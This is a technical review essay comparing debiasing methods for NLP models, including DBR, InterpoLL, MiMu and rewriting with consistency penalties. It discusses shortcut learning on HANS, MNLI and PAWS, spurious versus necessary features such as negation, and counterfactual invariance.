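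Over five runs, InterpoLL raised accuracy from 62.4% to 75.6% on HANS, from 55.9% to 68.7% on FEVER-Symmetric, and from 33.8% to 56.9% on PAWS. In-domain accuracy fell by 0.3 points on MNLI, 0.6 on FEVER and 0.4 on QQP. InterpoLL loses slightly more in-domain accuracy than DBR, but its out-of-domain gains are two to three times as large. It also needs less computation to train than DBR. Training InterpoLL on MNLI takes about 5 hours, compared with 4 for ordinary fine-tuning. DBR fine-tunes BERT twice and processes two versions of each example the second time, so it needs roughly three times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning even before it calculates the attributions.

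Korakakis and colleagues also tested mixup, which blends random pairs of examples and their labels without identifying shortcuts. It did about as well as DBR, scoring 69.3% ± 1.4 on HANS and losing 0.2 points on MNLI. So a gain of DBR's size does not show that a method identified the right words, or any shortcut.

Their other tests also suggest that higher HANS accuracy doesn't necessarily mean less shortcut learning. Three earlier methods had gained between 7 and 10 points on HANS, but they improved average accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.6 points on GLUE-X, which tests models on data from new sources. InterpoLL improved it by 3.1 points. Korakakis and colleagues also measured how easily a small classifier could recover lexical overlap from each model's internal vectors. On their scale, where higher means easier, ordinary BERT scored 2.9, product of experts 3.9, confidence regularisation 4.5 and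 InterpoLL 2.7. The two older methods had improved HANS accuracy while making overlap easier to recover, so they must have changed how the model uses that information instead of removing it.

In the same paper, Korakakis and colleagues gave 5% of the training examples wrong labels, and ordinary BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.9% to 41.8%. So few wrong labels should do far less damage, so there may be an error in that experiment. This does not invalidate the main results, but an independent test of InterpoLL would be valuable.

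*MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses masking in a way that is closer to DBR. It first trains a source model with an extra squared-error term meant to discourage confident mistakes. It then trains a target model to match the source model's outputs and attention weights, which a model uses to combine information from different tokens. During this second stage, it masks randomly chosen attention positions, whereas DBR tries to mask the most influential tokens. Masking 20% of positions worked best for text.

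MiMu scored 70.7% on HANS, 9.2 points above ordinary BERT. Without the second stage it scored 65.5%, and without the first stage's special loss it scored 68.8%. On MNLI, accuracy rose from 83.4% to 83.8% on the mismatched set but fell from 84.2% to 83.2% on the matched set, so Zhao and colleagues' claim that in-domain performance does not suffer is true only of the mismatched set. They give no spread over seeds for these results, so the gain has the same weakness as DBR's.

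On PAWS, MiMu shows the familiar shift towards predicting "non-duplicate". Accuracy rose from 23.2% to 54.6% on the non-duplicates and fell from 85.2% to 69.8% on the duplicates. Zhao and colleagues list 8,000 PAWS pairs instead of the usual 677 from Quora. They took the rival methods' scores from earlier work, so those scores may come from a different test set.

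## Whether the penalty itself reduces reliance

DBR gained about as much on HANS as mixup, which blends random examples without identifying shortcuts, so the gain does not show that the penalty made the model depend less on the masked words. Li and colleagues also offer evidence that is more direct, but the picture of attributions, the slower learning in the first epoch and the lower confidence all have other plausible explanations.

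### One sentence pair

The picture shows attributions for the "sweeney we are flying low" pair. Before debiasing, "sweeney" dominated them, and afterwards they were spread more evenly over more words. Li and colleagues conclude that the model relied less on the shortcut word and understood the meaning better.

However, the first model was close to guessing on this pair. It gave the wrong label a probability of 0.39, so the correct label had a probability between 0.22 and 0.39. A strong shortcut would normally produce a confident answer. The attributions are also for the correct label, which the model did not choose, so they do not explain its error.

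After DBR training, the model gave the correct label a probability of 0.68. That is an improvement, but two ordinary BERT models trained with different seeds could also differ this much on one pair. Because the penalty trains the model to change its prediction less when high-attribution tokens are masked, those tokens' attributions should fall whether or not they are shortcuts.

A better test would use held-out MNLI pairs that contain "not" but are not contradictions. Li and colleagues could measure how much "not" raises the probability of "contradiction" in several DBR models and several ordinary ones.

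### Slower learning and lower confidence

During the first epoch, the loss fell faster in ordinary training than with either version of DBR. Li and colleagues argue that models learn shortcut examples first, so the slower fall suggests that DBR shifts learning towards hard examples and away from shortcuts.

But DBR adds a penalty that can never be negative. If the plotted loss includes it, the DBR curve will be higher even when both models make the same predictions. Li and colleagues also used different batch sizes, 32 for the identification model and 18 for DBR. If the ordinary curve comes from the identification model and the horizontal axis counts training steps, that model had seen 1.8 times as many examples at each point.

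DBR's loss does not give hard examples more weight either. Every original example contributes its full cross-entropy, and soft masking applies the penalty most often to examples with a high shortcut degree. A more informative plot would show cross-entropy alone, separately for pairs where "not" predicts the label and pairs where it points to the wrong label.

The third piece of evidence is that the debiased model was less confident than the identification model, especially on FEVER and PAWS. Li and colleagues link high confidence to shortcut learning. But the penalty can reward lower confidence even when the masked words are sound evidence, as the worked example of the loss showed. The penalty's weight is twice as large on FEVER as on MNLI, which could explain the larger shift on FEVER. It cannot explain the shift on PAWS, because QQP and MNLI use the same weight.

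Temperature scaling can lower a model's confidence without changing any of its answers. With a constant of 2, it turns an output of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) into about (0.68, 0.16, 0.16), and applying it to every example would not change the HANS score.

### Two missing experiments

Li and colleagues compared hard masking, soft masking, and soft masking with a word filter. All three versions include the penalty and mask high-attribution tokens, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of either. Two further experiments could:

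1. **Labels without the penalty.** Train on the masked copies with their original labels and remove the divergence term. If HANS accuracy rises as much as with DBR, the penalty is unnecessary.
2. **Random tokens with the penalty.** Mask three randomly chosen tokens and leave the rest of DBR unchanged. If this works as well, so is the search for shortcut tokens.

The comparison of hard and soft masking weakly suggests that the penalty alone does not produce the gains. If it did, hard masking should do better because it applies the penalty to every example, but it did worse than soft masking on every test. However, hard masking also removes more real evidence, which could cancel out a benefit from the penalty.

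The ablations of Cutoff, the method that removes random parts of the input, are similar to both missing experiments. Training RoBERTa on labelled altered copies accounted for most of its gain on MNLI. Shen and colleagues then added the penalty at different weights:

| Penalty weight | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI accuracy | 88.21 | 88.27 | 88.32 | 88.36 | 88.12 |

Each step of the seemingly smooth rise, up to a weight of 1, amounts to only four to six sentence pairs. In English-to-German translation, the altered copies raised the BLEU score from 28.2 to 28.9, and the penalty raised it to 29.1.

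Shen and colleagues also compared different kinds of removal, with the penalty included. Removing random tokens and removing random embedding dimensions both gave 88.2% on MNLI, compared with 87.6% for ordinary RoBERTa, and both averaged 87.0 across eight language tasks. Removing dimensions takes away part of every word's vector but no whole words, so the gain does not seem to depend on hiding particular words.

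These are all in-domain results, however, and the effect of a penalty on HANS could be different.

### Rewriting sentences with and without a penalty

Alavi did test the effect of a penalty on HANS, using rewritten sentence pairs instead of masked ones. The language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received each of 50,000 pairs with its correct label and rewrote it twice under each of 12 instructions, without changing the label. The instructions included adding or removing negation, raising or lowering word overlap, lengthening or shortening the hypothesis, and changing names or style. Including light paraphrases for comparison, the model produced 1.3 million rewrites.

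A second model, DeBERTa-v3-large, filtered the rewrites. A rewrite passed only if the model had classified the original pair correctly and still gave the correct label a probability of at least 0.5 on the rewritten pair. Another check removed unnatural text.

Alavi fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI for three epochs, then trained it further on labelled original and rewritten pairs. One version added a penalty on the KL divergence between the model's outputs on the original and the rewrite, and another omitted it. The table gives averages over three seeds, with standard deviations for HANS. Since HANS is half entailments and half non-entailments, accuracy on the entailments can be calculated from the other two scores. For the accepted rewrites of 3,000 MNLI evaluation pairs, the last column gives the share that changed the model's prediction.

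| Training | MNLI | HANS | Entailments | Non-entailments | Changed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.6 | 59.0 ± 1.2 | 98.0 | 20.0 | 10.9% |
| Rewrites and penalty, 4,000 steps | 84.6 | 59.4 ± 0.5 | 98.7 | 20.1 | 8.8% |
| Rewrites and penalty, 12,000 steps | 84.5 | 63.3 ± 0.4 | 98.1 | 28.5 | 8.6% |
| Rewrites without penalty, 12,000 steps | 84.5 | 64.7 ± 1.3 | 97.7 | 31.7 | 8.8% |
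| Selected rewrites and penalty, 4,000 steps | 84.8 | 57.2 ± 1.2 | 98.9 | 15.5 | 8.6% |
| Product of experts, known shortcut | 83.3 | 69.8 ± 2.2 | 81.1 | 58.5 | 11.8% |

After 12,000 steps, the model trained without the penalty scored 1.4 points higher on HANS than the model trained with it. With three seeds each, the difference could easily be chance, and the penalty could still add about a point. However, it is unlikely to account for most of the gain.

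Two other results from the same study are consistent with this. Average accuracy on six sets of pairs, each testing a different shortcut, was 65.4% with the penalty and 66.4% without it, although some of those pairs come from HANS. When Alavi trained on rewrites based on BERT's mistakes, HANS accuracy was 62.9% with the penalty and 62.8% without it.

This is good evidence that a penalty adds little once a model trains on labelled, meaning-preserving rewrites. It is weaker evidence about DBR, which masks words and gives its copies no labels. Training on labelled masked copies might work as well as DBR's penalty, but this is untested. Alavi also did not search for the best penalty weight, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment.

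Some of the gain from rewriting may come from longer training. The experiment had no control that continued for 12,000 steps without rewrites. The additional training took about as long as the original fine-tuning, and HANS accuracy barely rose in the first 4,000 steps. The rewrites based on BERT's mistakes make this explanation more plausible. They changed mainly style and complexity, because the search had not identified overlap or negation, yet HANS accuracy rose by 3.8 points. The missing control does not affect the comparison between training with and without the penalty, since both versions trained for the same number of steps.

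Alavi used a product of experts whose weak model was built on hand-made measures of the HANS shortcuts. It raised accuracy on the non-entailments by 38.5 points, far more than any of the rewriting methods did. But accuracy fell by about 17 points on the entailments and 1.3 points on MNLI, so part of the gain reflects a general shift towards predicting "non-entailment". The rewriting methods kept their accuracy on the entailments.

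### Stable predictions without better accuracy

The penalty is meant to keep the model's prediction the same when irrelevant parts of the input change. Alavi's results show that a model can become more consistent in this way without doing better on HANS. After 4,000 steps with all 12 kinds of rewrite, the share of changed predictions had fallen from 10.9% to 8.8%, but HANS accuracy had barely changed. Over the next 8,000 steps, HANS accuracy rose by 3.9 points while the share of changed predictions hardly moved.

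The version with selected rewrites used only instructions that had the clearest effect on the model's scores and passed an audit. It cut the share of predictions that changed to 8.6%, but HANS accuracy fell from 59.0% to 57.2%. The fall may be chance, since each average has a standard deviation of 1.2 points over three runs. After 12,000 steps, the same method reached 62.4% accuracy on HANS, and the share of changed predictions again moved little. The product of experts had the highest HANS accuracy and changed its predictions more often than ordinary BERT.

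One reason for the mismatch is that the rewrites contained very few pairs like those in HANS. At most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites were non-entailments whose hypothesis used only words from the premise. A model's predictions can become stable across thousands of changes in name and style while it still predicts "entailment" whenever the hypothesis's words all appear in the premise.

A model's predictions can also be stable because it ignores something important. Alavi trained a system to choose the instructions that changed BERT's predictions most. In every seed, it first chose the instruction to make the hypothesis longer. This instruction also produced the largest rise in an independent model's disagreement with the label, at 6.6 points. HANS accuracy fell to 56.6% after this first choice and reached 62.3% only after the system added further instructions. DBR selects tokens by their influence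 in a similar way, so it may also favour alterations that change the correct answer.

A penalty can make a model much less sensitive to a narrow change, as Garg and colleagues found when they swapped identity words. In Alavi's experiment, the penalty had almost no effect on how often predictions changed. This may be because the input changes in that experiment were much more varied, but the two penalties also differed in form and weight.

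DBR's penalty probably makes the model less sensitive to masking the selected tokens, because training rewards this. Li and colleagues could confirm it by measuring the divergence on held-out pairs. It is harder to establish whether lower sensitivity to those tokens improves the model's predictions.

### Switching to another shortcut

A model that stops using one shortcut may start using another. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) tested this in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* by adding two artificial cues to six tasks, three with sequences of numbers and three with English sentences. Both cues predicted the label. The debiasing methods targeted the first cue and had no information about the second.

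One task was to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing, for example "What the group hate most is the sickness" and the same sentence with "illness" in place of "sickness". The known cue was a word. "Like" replaced "hate" in matching pairs, and "love" replaced it in non-matching pairs. The hidden cue was a relation between the sentences. Both sentences in a matching pair began with the same added phrase, while those in a non-matching pair began with different ones.

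The table compares ordinary BERT training with product of experts, using results from Ravichander and colleagues. For each cue, a score of 0.5 means the predictions do not follow it, and 1 means they always do. The last column gives accuracy on examples without either cue. All results are averages over five seeds.

| Task | Known cue | Hidden cue | Accuracy without cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the first numbers | 0.99 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.60 | 94.5% → 94.0% |
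| Compare sums of five numbers | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.61 → 0.63 | 83.0% → 80.8% |
| Test sums for divisibility | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.69 → 0.99 | 49.9% → 50.0% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.90 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 67.6% → 70.1% |
| Logic with "and" and "or" | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.64 → 0.75 | 100% → 93.8% |
| Resolve pronouns | 0.92 → 0.48 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 50.2% → 50.6% |

Product of experts almost eliminated reliance on the known cue in every task, so the method would look completely successful if only that cue were tested. But it increased reliance on the hidden cue in all six tasks, and it noticeably improved accuracy only for synonyms and antonyms. Example reweighting also increased reliance on the hidden cue in all six. Confidence regularisation increased it in only three tasks and reduced it in the other three, although Ravichander and colleagues describe the shift as consistent across methods.

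The shift was largest for divisibility and pronouns, where BERT's accuracy without the cues was no better than chance. Cross-entropy still rewards correct answers on the training data, so a model that cannot learn the task can lower the loss only by using the remaining cue.

Ravichander and colleagues then removed the hidden cue from the data, leaving only the cue that the methods targeted. Debiasing clearly helped on just one task, comparing the first numbers, where accuracy rose from 86.7% to 95.5% with reweighting and to 95.2% with product of experts. On the other tasks, no method gained more than 2.5 points, and some lost accuracy. For example, product of experts lowered accuracy on comparing sums from 85.3% to 69.8%. They conclude that debiasing can help when a model is able to learn the task but relies on a shortcut instead, and that it cannot give the model an ability it lacks.

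BERT scores close to 100% on HANS after training on similar pairs, so an inability to learn the distinctions is not the main obstacle there. However, MNLI contains several shortcuts, and suppressing one could increase reliance on another.

This study did not test DBR, and artificial cues are simpler than those in real text. DBR might handle two cue words better than a method that targets only one, since it masks three tokens at once. But the hidden cues mostly depended on a match between the two inputs, as lexical overlap does. DBR has no direct way to mask such a match, and its penalty could push the model towards relying on it once the cue words are gone.

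### What the model still encodes

Researchers can also use a probe to look for shortcut information inside a trained model. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as lexical overlap, from the model's internal vectors.

According to Ravichander and colleagues, Mendelson and Belinkov found in 2021 that debiasing against a shortcut may make it more strongly encoded in a model's internal vectors. Korakakis and colleagues' results for product of experts and confidence regularisation fit this pattern.

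A debiased model can use information about word overlap to avoid being misled by it. It might learn to give more weight to word order when two sentences share all their words, which requires detecting the overlap. A model that answers "non-entailment" more often for high-overlap pairs would also need to detect it.

A probe therefore cannot show whether a model relies on a shortcut. Ravichander and colleagues make this point about probes in general, so they measured predictions instead. Removing the overlap information from the vectors and counting how many answers change would be more informative.

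Li and colleagues did not probe their DBR model. Their penalty compares only the final output distributions, so the model can satisfy it while still fully representing "not" in its internal vectors. The penalty can also remove information, as it did in Garg and colleagues' classifier, which learned nearly identical vectors for different identity words. A probe could show which of these happened in DBR, which would matter for pairs in which "not" is needed.

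### What an out-of-domain score can show

The strongest evidence for DBR is still its accuracy on the out-of-domain sets. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such scores track shortcut use in question answering, where a model finds the answer to a question in a passage. It ranked models trained on the same dataset, SQuAD, in two ways.

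The first ranking used accuracy on other question-answering datasets. The second used five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer near words from the question. For each shortcut, Štefánik and colleagues divided the SQuAD validation questions into those it could solve and those it could not, and measured how much accuracy dropped on the second group.

The rankings were compared using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.70 means the two rankings put 85% of all pairs of models in the same order.

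| Dataset used for accuracy | Tau with average shortcut ranking | Pairs of models in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | about 90% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 88% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | about 88% |
| SQuAD validation set (in-domain) | 0.70 | 85% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | about 62% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | about 54% |

The paper gives slightly higher values elsewhere for TriviaQA (0.87) and AdversarialQA (0.78), but the order is the same. Three of the out-of-domain sets were a little better than in-domain accuracy at ranking models by shortcut use, and two were much worse. NaturalQuestions was barely better than chance. NewsQA ranked most models well but put the wrong one first. Choosing the top model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could mean using one that depended on shortcuts 23% more than the best model.

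This is partly because the datasets share shortcuts. When Štefánik and colleagues trained a model on TriviaQA, its accuracy dropped by an average of 15.3% where the shortcuts did not work, compared with 3.2% for the same kind of model trained on SQuAD. A model can therefore score well on a dataset from a new source by using the same shortcuts that worked on its training data.

HANS, PAWS and FEVER-Symmetric largely avoid this problem because researchers built each to make one kind of shortcut fail. A higher score on them is better evidence of reduced shortcut reliance than a higher score on an arbitrary new dataset. But none of them focuses on negation in natural language inference, the clearest shortcut among DBR's selected tokens. MNLI-hard covers negation only in part, along with other words that hint at the label.

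The method that Štefánik and colleagues used to measure shortcut reliance could fill this gap without new data. Li and colleagues could take the MNLI development examples that contain a negation word and compare accuracy on contradictions with accuracy on entailments and neutral pairs. If the difference is smaller for DBR than for ordinary BERT over several seeds, and accuracy on the contradictions has not fallen sharply, DBR has probably reduced reliance on negation. Running the same comparison on a model trained on labelled masked copies would show whether the penalty was responsible.

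## When the masked words carry the meaning

DBR masks some words that any reader would need. In an example from *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022), the premise is "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow", and the label is "contradiction". If DBR masks "not", the answer depends on the missing word. With "also" in the gap, the premise would entail the hypothesis.

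A perfect model would therefore be certain of "contradiction" on the original and uncertain on the masked copy. If it assigns the copy probabilities of 0.2 for "contradiction", 0.6 for "entailment" and 0.2 for "neutral", the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two outputs is 0.42. With a weight of 1.5, the penalty adds 0.63 to a loss that would otherwise be zero. The model can lower the penalty by answering "contradiction" without seeing "not", but it might then give the same answer to "The differential will grow", where that answer is wrong.

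Cross-entropy limits the damage, because the training data also contain unmasked sentences without "not", and the model still has to get those right. BERT might also satisfy the penalty by guessing the hidden word, as it did in pre-training. Since DBR masks influential words, a mask after "will" may often hide a negation. A model that learned to treat the mask as a sign of contradiction could go on using "not" as before, and the penalty would then have little effect either way.

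### Whether soft masking answers the objection

Li and colleagues acknowledge that hard masking can hide the words that carry a sentence's meaning. In the film review "The movie I saw last night is so excellent", for example, it might hide "excellent", the only word that expresses an opinion. They address this with soft masking, which usually leaves examples with a low shortcut degree unmasked.

But the shortcut degree depends on how confident the bias-only model is, and "excellent" lets that model predict "positive" with confidence. Suppose it outputs (0.95, 0.05) for the review containing "excellent" and (0.55, 0.45) for another whose three selected words are "plot", "actor" and "ending". If these are the most and least confident outputs in the batch, DBR always masks "excellent" and never masks those three. Soft masking protects words that do not predict the label by themselves, so it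 fails on the example Li and colleagues use to motivate it.

It should work better for the sentence pairs in DBR's own tasks. Whether one sentence follows from another depends on both, so three words out of context should rarely be enough to determine the answer, and a confident prediction from them suggests a shortcut. But even there, "not" is both a cue that annotators overused and a word the reader needs, and the bias-only model's confidence can't be used to distinguish between these roles.

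On the MNLI development set, soft masking did not lower accuracy, and hard masking lowered it by only 0.6 points. Gains elsewhere could still hide a loss on pairs that depend on negation. To check, Li and colleagues could delete "not" from held-out contradictions, relabel the pairs by hand, and see whether the DBR model changes its answer as often as ordinary BERT does.

### Irrelevant words and necessary words

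Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers use "spurious" for two kinds of feature that call for different treatment. They distinguish them with two probabilities from the theory of causation:

- **Probability of necessity.** Take examples that have both the feature and the label, and replace the feature with something else that fits. This is the probability that the correct label changes.
- **Probability of sufficiency.** Take examples that have neither the feature nor the label, and add the feature. This is the probability that the label becomes correct.

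A feature's spuriousness is 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. A director's name in a film review has about zero probability of necessity and about zero probability of sufficiency, so a model should ignore it. "Not" has a high probability of necessity for the label "contradiction" but a low probability of sufficiency, so a model should use it together with the rest of the sentence.

These are averages over contexts. If the premise is "The woman was happy" and the hypothesis is "The woman angrily remarked 'This will not work!'", the pair would still be a contradiction without the word "not".

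To estimate necessity on MNLI, Joshi and colleagues used RoBERTa to replace the feature in 20 random examples and labelled the results themselves. They got 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for lexical overlap and 0 for punctuation. Even if all 20 examples contained a negation, the true value for negation could be anywhere from roughly 0.6 to 0.9, but it is clearly not zero. In DBR's selections, "not", "no" and "never" are the words most strongly linked to "contradiction". The penalty therefore probably trains the model towards the wrong behaviour in most contradictions where DBR masks one of these words.

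Negation correlates with "contradiction" both because it changes the meaning of sentences and because annotators found it an easy way to write contradictions. An ideal remedy would remove only the part that comes from the annotators' habit.

Joshi and colleagues then used RoBERTa-large to test how existing remedies affect each kind of feature. They created an irrelevant feature by adding "!!" to the end of a quarter of the MNLI hypotheses, 90% of them in neutral pairs. They used lexical overlap as the necessary feature.

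In one experiment, researchers balanced the data so that the feature no longer predicted the label, then trained models on only one group of pairs, such as those with high overlap, and tested them on the other. Accuracy hardly depended on whether the pairs had "!!", but models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments.

The two groups seem to require different knowledge. To get from "It stayed cold for the whole week" to "It stayed cold for the entire week", a model needs to know that "whole" and "entire" are synonyms, while getting from "He lives in the northern part of Canada" to "He stays in a cold place" requires knowing that northern Canada is cold. Breaking the correlation does not teach the model either kind of knowledge.

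Another experiment removed the feature from the model's internal vectors. The method, iterative null-space projection, trains a linear classifier to detect the feature, deletes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats. After about 300 rounds, overlap was much harder to detect, and accuracy on high-overlap non-entailments had fallen sharply. Removing "!!" made little difference. Some of the accuracy lost when overlap was removed may come from deleting so many directions, since the vectors have only 1,024 dimensions.

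A small artificial task helps show why. Each input is a sequence of ten numbers, and the label is 1 if the first two match. The number 2 is irrelevant in the first version of the task, but its presence reverses the label in the second. In the second version, a model needs to know whether 2 is present to answer each example correctly, even when the data are balanced so that 2 alone doesn't predict the label. The presence of 2 stayed easy to detect in the model's internal vectors in that version, but in the first version it became harder to detect as its correlation with the label fell.

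This may explain why debiased models often still encode overlap. Joshi and colleagues used the same scale as Korakakis and colleagues, on which a higher score means a feature is easier to recover. Overlap scored 3.5 after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.2 after product of experts. The score for "!!" fell from 47.6 to 42.9 with product of experts and to 10.2 with balanced data, but rose slightly to 48.5 with debiased focal loss, an exception to the pattern.

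They also found that HANS may exaggerate how much models rely on overlap. BERT correctly classified 12.9% of the non-entailments in HANS, but 82.5% of the non-entailments in the MNLI development set where over 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. HANS uses passive sentences and words such as "probably" in ways that are rare in MNLI, so some of BERT's failures may come from unfamiliar constructions. But many high-overlap non-entailments in MNLI contain a negation, so BERT may have scored higher there partly by using the negation shortcut.

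### When a prediction should stay the same

The requirement behind DBR's penalty resembles what Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call counterfactual invariance. Let *Z* be something that should not affect the prediction, such as a film's genre when the task is to predict a reviewer's rating. Let *X*(*z*) be the text that the reviewer would have written if *Z* had been *z* and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

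*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for all values *z* and *z*′

A masked copy is a poor substitute for *X*(*z*′), because an annotator who had avoided negation would have written a different complete sentence, such as "The differential will stay the same".

Veitch and colleagues proved that invariance helps with distribution shifts that change only the non-causal association between *Z* and the label, leaving the causal structure and label frequencies the same. Under further conditions, the invariant predictor with the lowest loss on the training distribution also has the lowest loss of any invariant predictor on the new distribution. One sufficient condition is that the label causes the text, as when a reviewer writes to explain a rating.

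If the text causes the label, the association must be purely spurious, meaning that once we know *Z* and the part of the text that *Z* does not affect, the rest of the text provides no more information about the label. The association must also have arisen in certain ways.

The guarantee holds only in comparison with other invariant predictors. A predictor that is not invariant may do better on every distribution, because invariance discards everything in the text that *Z* affects, including useful evidence. Veitch and colleagues again had to assume that the association was purely spurious to show that the invariant predictor is also the best choice for the worst case. That assumption is implausible for a word like "not", which changes the meaning of the text.

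Real data seldom contain two versions of the same text, so the penalties apply to differences in the model's outputs between groups of real examples. The conditional penalty compares outputs for texts that have the same label but different values of *Z*. The marginal penalty compares outputs across values of *Z* regardless of label.

One experiment tested both the marginal and the conditional penalty on MNLI, with *Z* recording whether the hypothesis contained a negation word. Annotators had written each hypothesis to fit a given label, so the label caused the text, and in theory the conditional penalty was the better choice. It greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where the model did worst, and only slightly lowered overall accuracy. The marginal penalty brought no improvement. When its weight was too large, the conditional penalty made the model give every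 pair the same answer.

A model that judges every pair correctly and with certainty has a conditional penalty of zero, because it answers "contradiction" for every contradiction, with or without a negation. Its marginal penalty is above zero because contradictions are more common among pairs with a negation. DBR's penalty is also above zero, because the right answer often becomes unclear when "not" is masked. The conditional penalty therefore suits necessary words better, but someone has to name the suspected feature first.

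The wrong penalty can also make a model less stable. When Veitch and colleagues trained a model to predict from a review whether a product had a "Clothing" tag, the marginal penalty made its predictions more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives.

They describe their restrictive causal assumptions as the main limitation. In particular, the part of the text that *Z* does not affect must also be statistically independent of *Z*. Otherwise, the method discards more information than it should.

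### Disagreement over the word "spurious"

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take a much broader view in *Competency Problems*, arguing that every simple correlation between a feature and a label in complex language tasks is spurious. Under their criterion, as Eisenstein (2022) restates it in *Informativeness and Invariance*, a word is spurious unless all labels are equally likely when it is present. By this definition, both "pizza" and "amazing" can be spurious in "the pizza was amazing". Gardner and colleagues reason that context can reverse the effect of any word, so a model that relies on one word has not learned the task.

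Eisenstein shows that this criterion and counterfactual invariance can disagree in both directions. Suppose half of the positive reviews say "was delicious" and half say "wasn't disappointing", while half of the negative ones say "was disappointing" and half say "wasn't delicious". Neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label by itself, but changing either one reverses the sentiment. Conversely, if reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" predicts a positive label even though replacing it with "sushi" would not change a sentence's sentiment.

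Perfect balance is also very rare. In this example, even a slight difference in how often positive and negative reviews use negation would make at least one of the words predictive. Eisenstein concludes that researchers should focus on words that predict the label without affecting it, and that identifying them requires knowledge of the task.

Joshi and colleagues define spuriousness almost as broadly as Gardner and colleagues, and admit that their definition could make every feature spurious to some degree. They disagree with Gardner and colleagues about what a model should do, and reject both a uniform distribution of labels and invariance as goals for necessary words.

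These accounts don't support ignoring "not" when it decides the answer. Even the broad criterion concerns only what a word predicts by itself, so a model can still use the word in combination with others. DBR is stricter, because it penalises the model for changing its output when the word is removed from a particular sentence. Eisenstein adds that neither criterion gives a reason to single out "wasn't" rather than "delicious", which makes it doubtful that an automatic score could do so.

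### How many bad edits a model can tolerate

Any method that alters its training examples will sometimes change the correct answer. Alavi calculated how often this can happen before a model fails on the examples where its shortcuts mislead. The calculation makes strong assumptions:

- There are two equally common labels, one core feature and several shortcuts. The core feature agrees with the label with probability *p*, each shortcut has its own probability, and all of them are independent once the label is known.
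- The model is a logistic regression trained on unlimited data.
- Every training example is an edited copy that keeps its original label. The edits randomise some of the shortcuts, which Alavi calls covered, and leave the rest uncovered.
- A share *δ* of the copies, chosen at random, also have their core feature reversed. These are the label-changing edits.

After editing, the core feature agrees with the label with probability *p*(1 − *δ*) + (1 − *p*)*δ*, which equals *p* − *δ*(2*p* − 1). If one shortcut with reliability *s* remains uncovered, the model can overrule it only while the core feature is more reliable in the edited data. This gives the condition

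*δ* < (*p* − *s*) / (2*p* − 1)

If no shortcut remains, *s* is 0.5. If several remain, their odds multiply. Two shortcuts with a reliability of 0.8 have odds of 4 to 1 each and 16 to 1 together, so *s* is 16/17, or about 0.94. The table uses *p* = 0.95.

| Uncovered shortcuts | *s* | Tolerable share of label-changing edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One with reliability 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
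| One with reliability 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Two with reliability 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

The formula suggests that DBR has little room for error on MNLI, because DBR leaves overlap largely uncovered. But we cannot use the formula to set a threshold for DBR, because "not" is both part of the core evidence and a shortcut, DBR's bad edits are concentrated in particular examples, and its masked copies have no labels.

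Masking also hides evidence rather than reversing it. If Alavi's model treated a masked core feature as zero and masks were placed at random, training on labelled copies would leave that feature's weight unchanged, because a missing value favours neither label. Penalising the change in output would still reduce the weight.

In a more extreme version of the model, the core feature and the uncovered shortcuts predict the label correctly in every training example. A single label-changing edit can then push the classifier towards ignoring the core feature completely. The classifier approaches that limit very slowly, but in a simulation with 1,000 points, accuracy on the worst-affected group of examples fell to zero within 873 training steps. One genuine example in which an uncovered shortcut misleads is enough to restore some weight to the core feature. MNLI has such examples, so this result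 probably does not apply to it.

### The penalty on images with bad edits

Alavi also tested bad edits on composite photographs of land birds and water birds, which a network had to tell apart. In training, the background matched the type of bird in 95% of images, and a watermark matched it in 90%. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over the groups of images defined by which shortcuts mislead, was 66.5% after ordinary training and 98.2% when the edits randomised both shortcuts.

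In 10% of the edits, Alavi then pasted in a bird of the other type but kept the original label, which was now wrong. Worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with a KL penalty on the difference between the outputs for the original and edited images, and 96.9% without it.

Without the penalty, a bad edit is just one wrongly labelled image. The penalty also pushes the model to give the same output for two images of different types of bird, which encourages it to pay less attention to the bird. In the same way, DBR's penalty encourages the model to pay less attention to the masked word, even when that word determines the answer.

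The penalty had little benefit to offset this drawback. When the edits were all correct, it raised worst-group accuracy from 93.5% to 94.2% on a standard bird dataset and changed it from 94.1% to 93.9% on images of cars, which is well within the variation between runs. For this reason, Alavi left it out of the default version of a later method. These results and the HANS experiment, where the penalty also did not improve accuracy, suggest that training on labelled copies is safer when some edits may be wrong. However, the evidence comes from one author's experiments, none of which used masked words.

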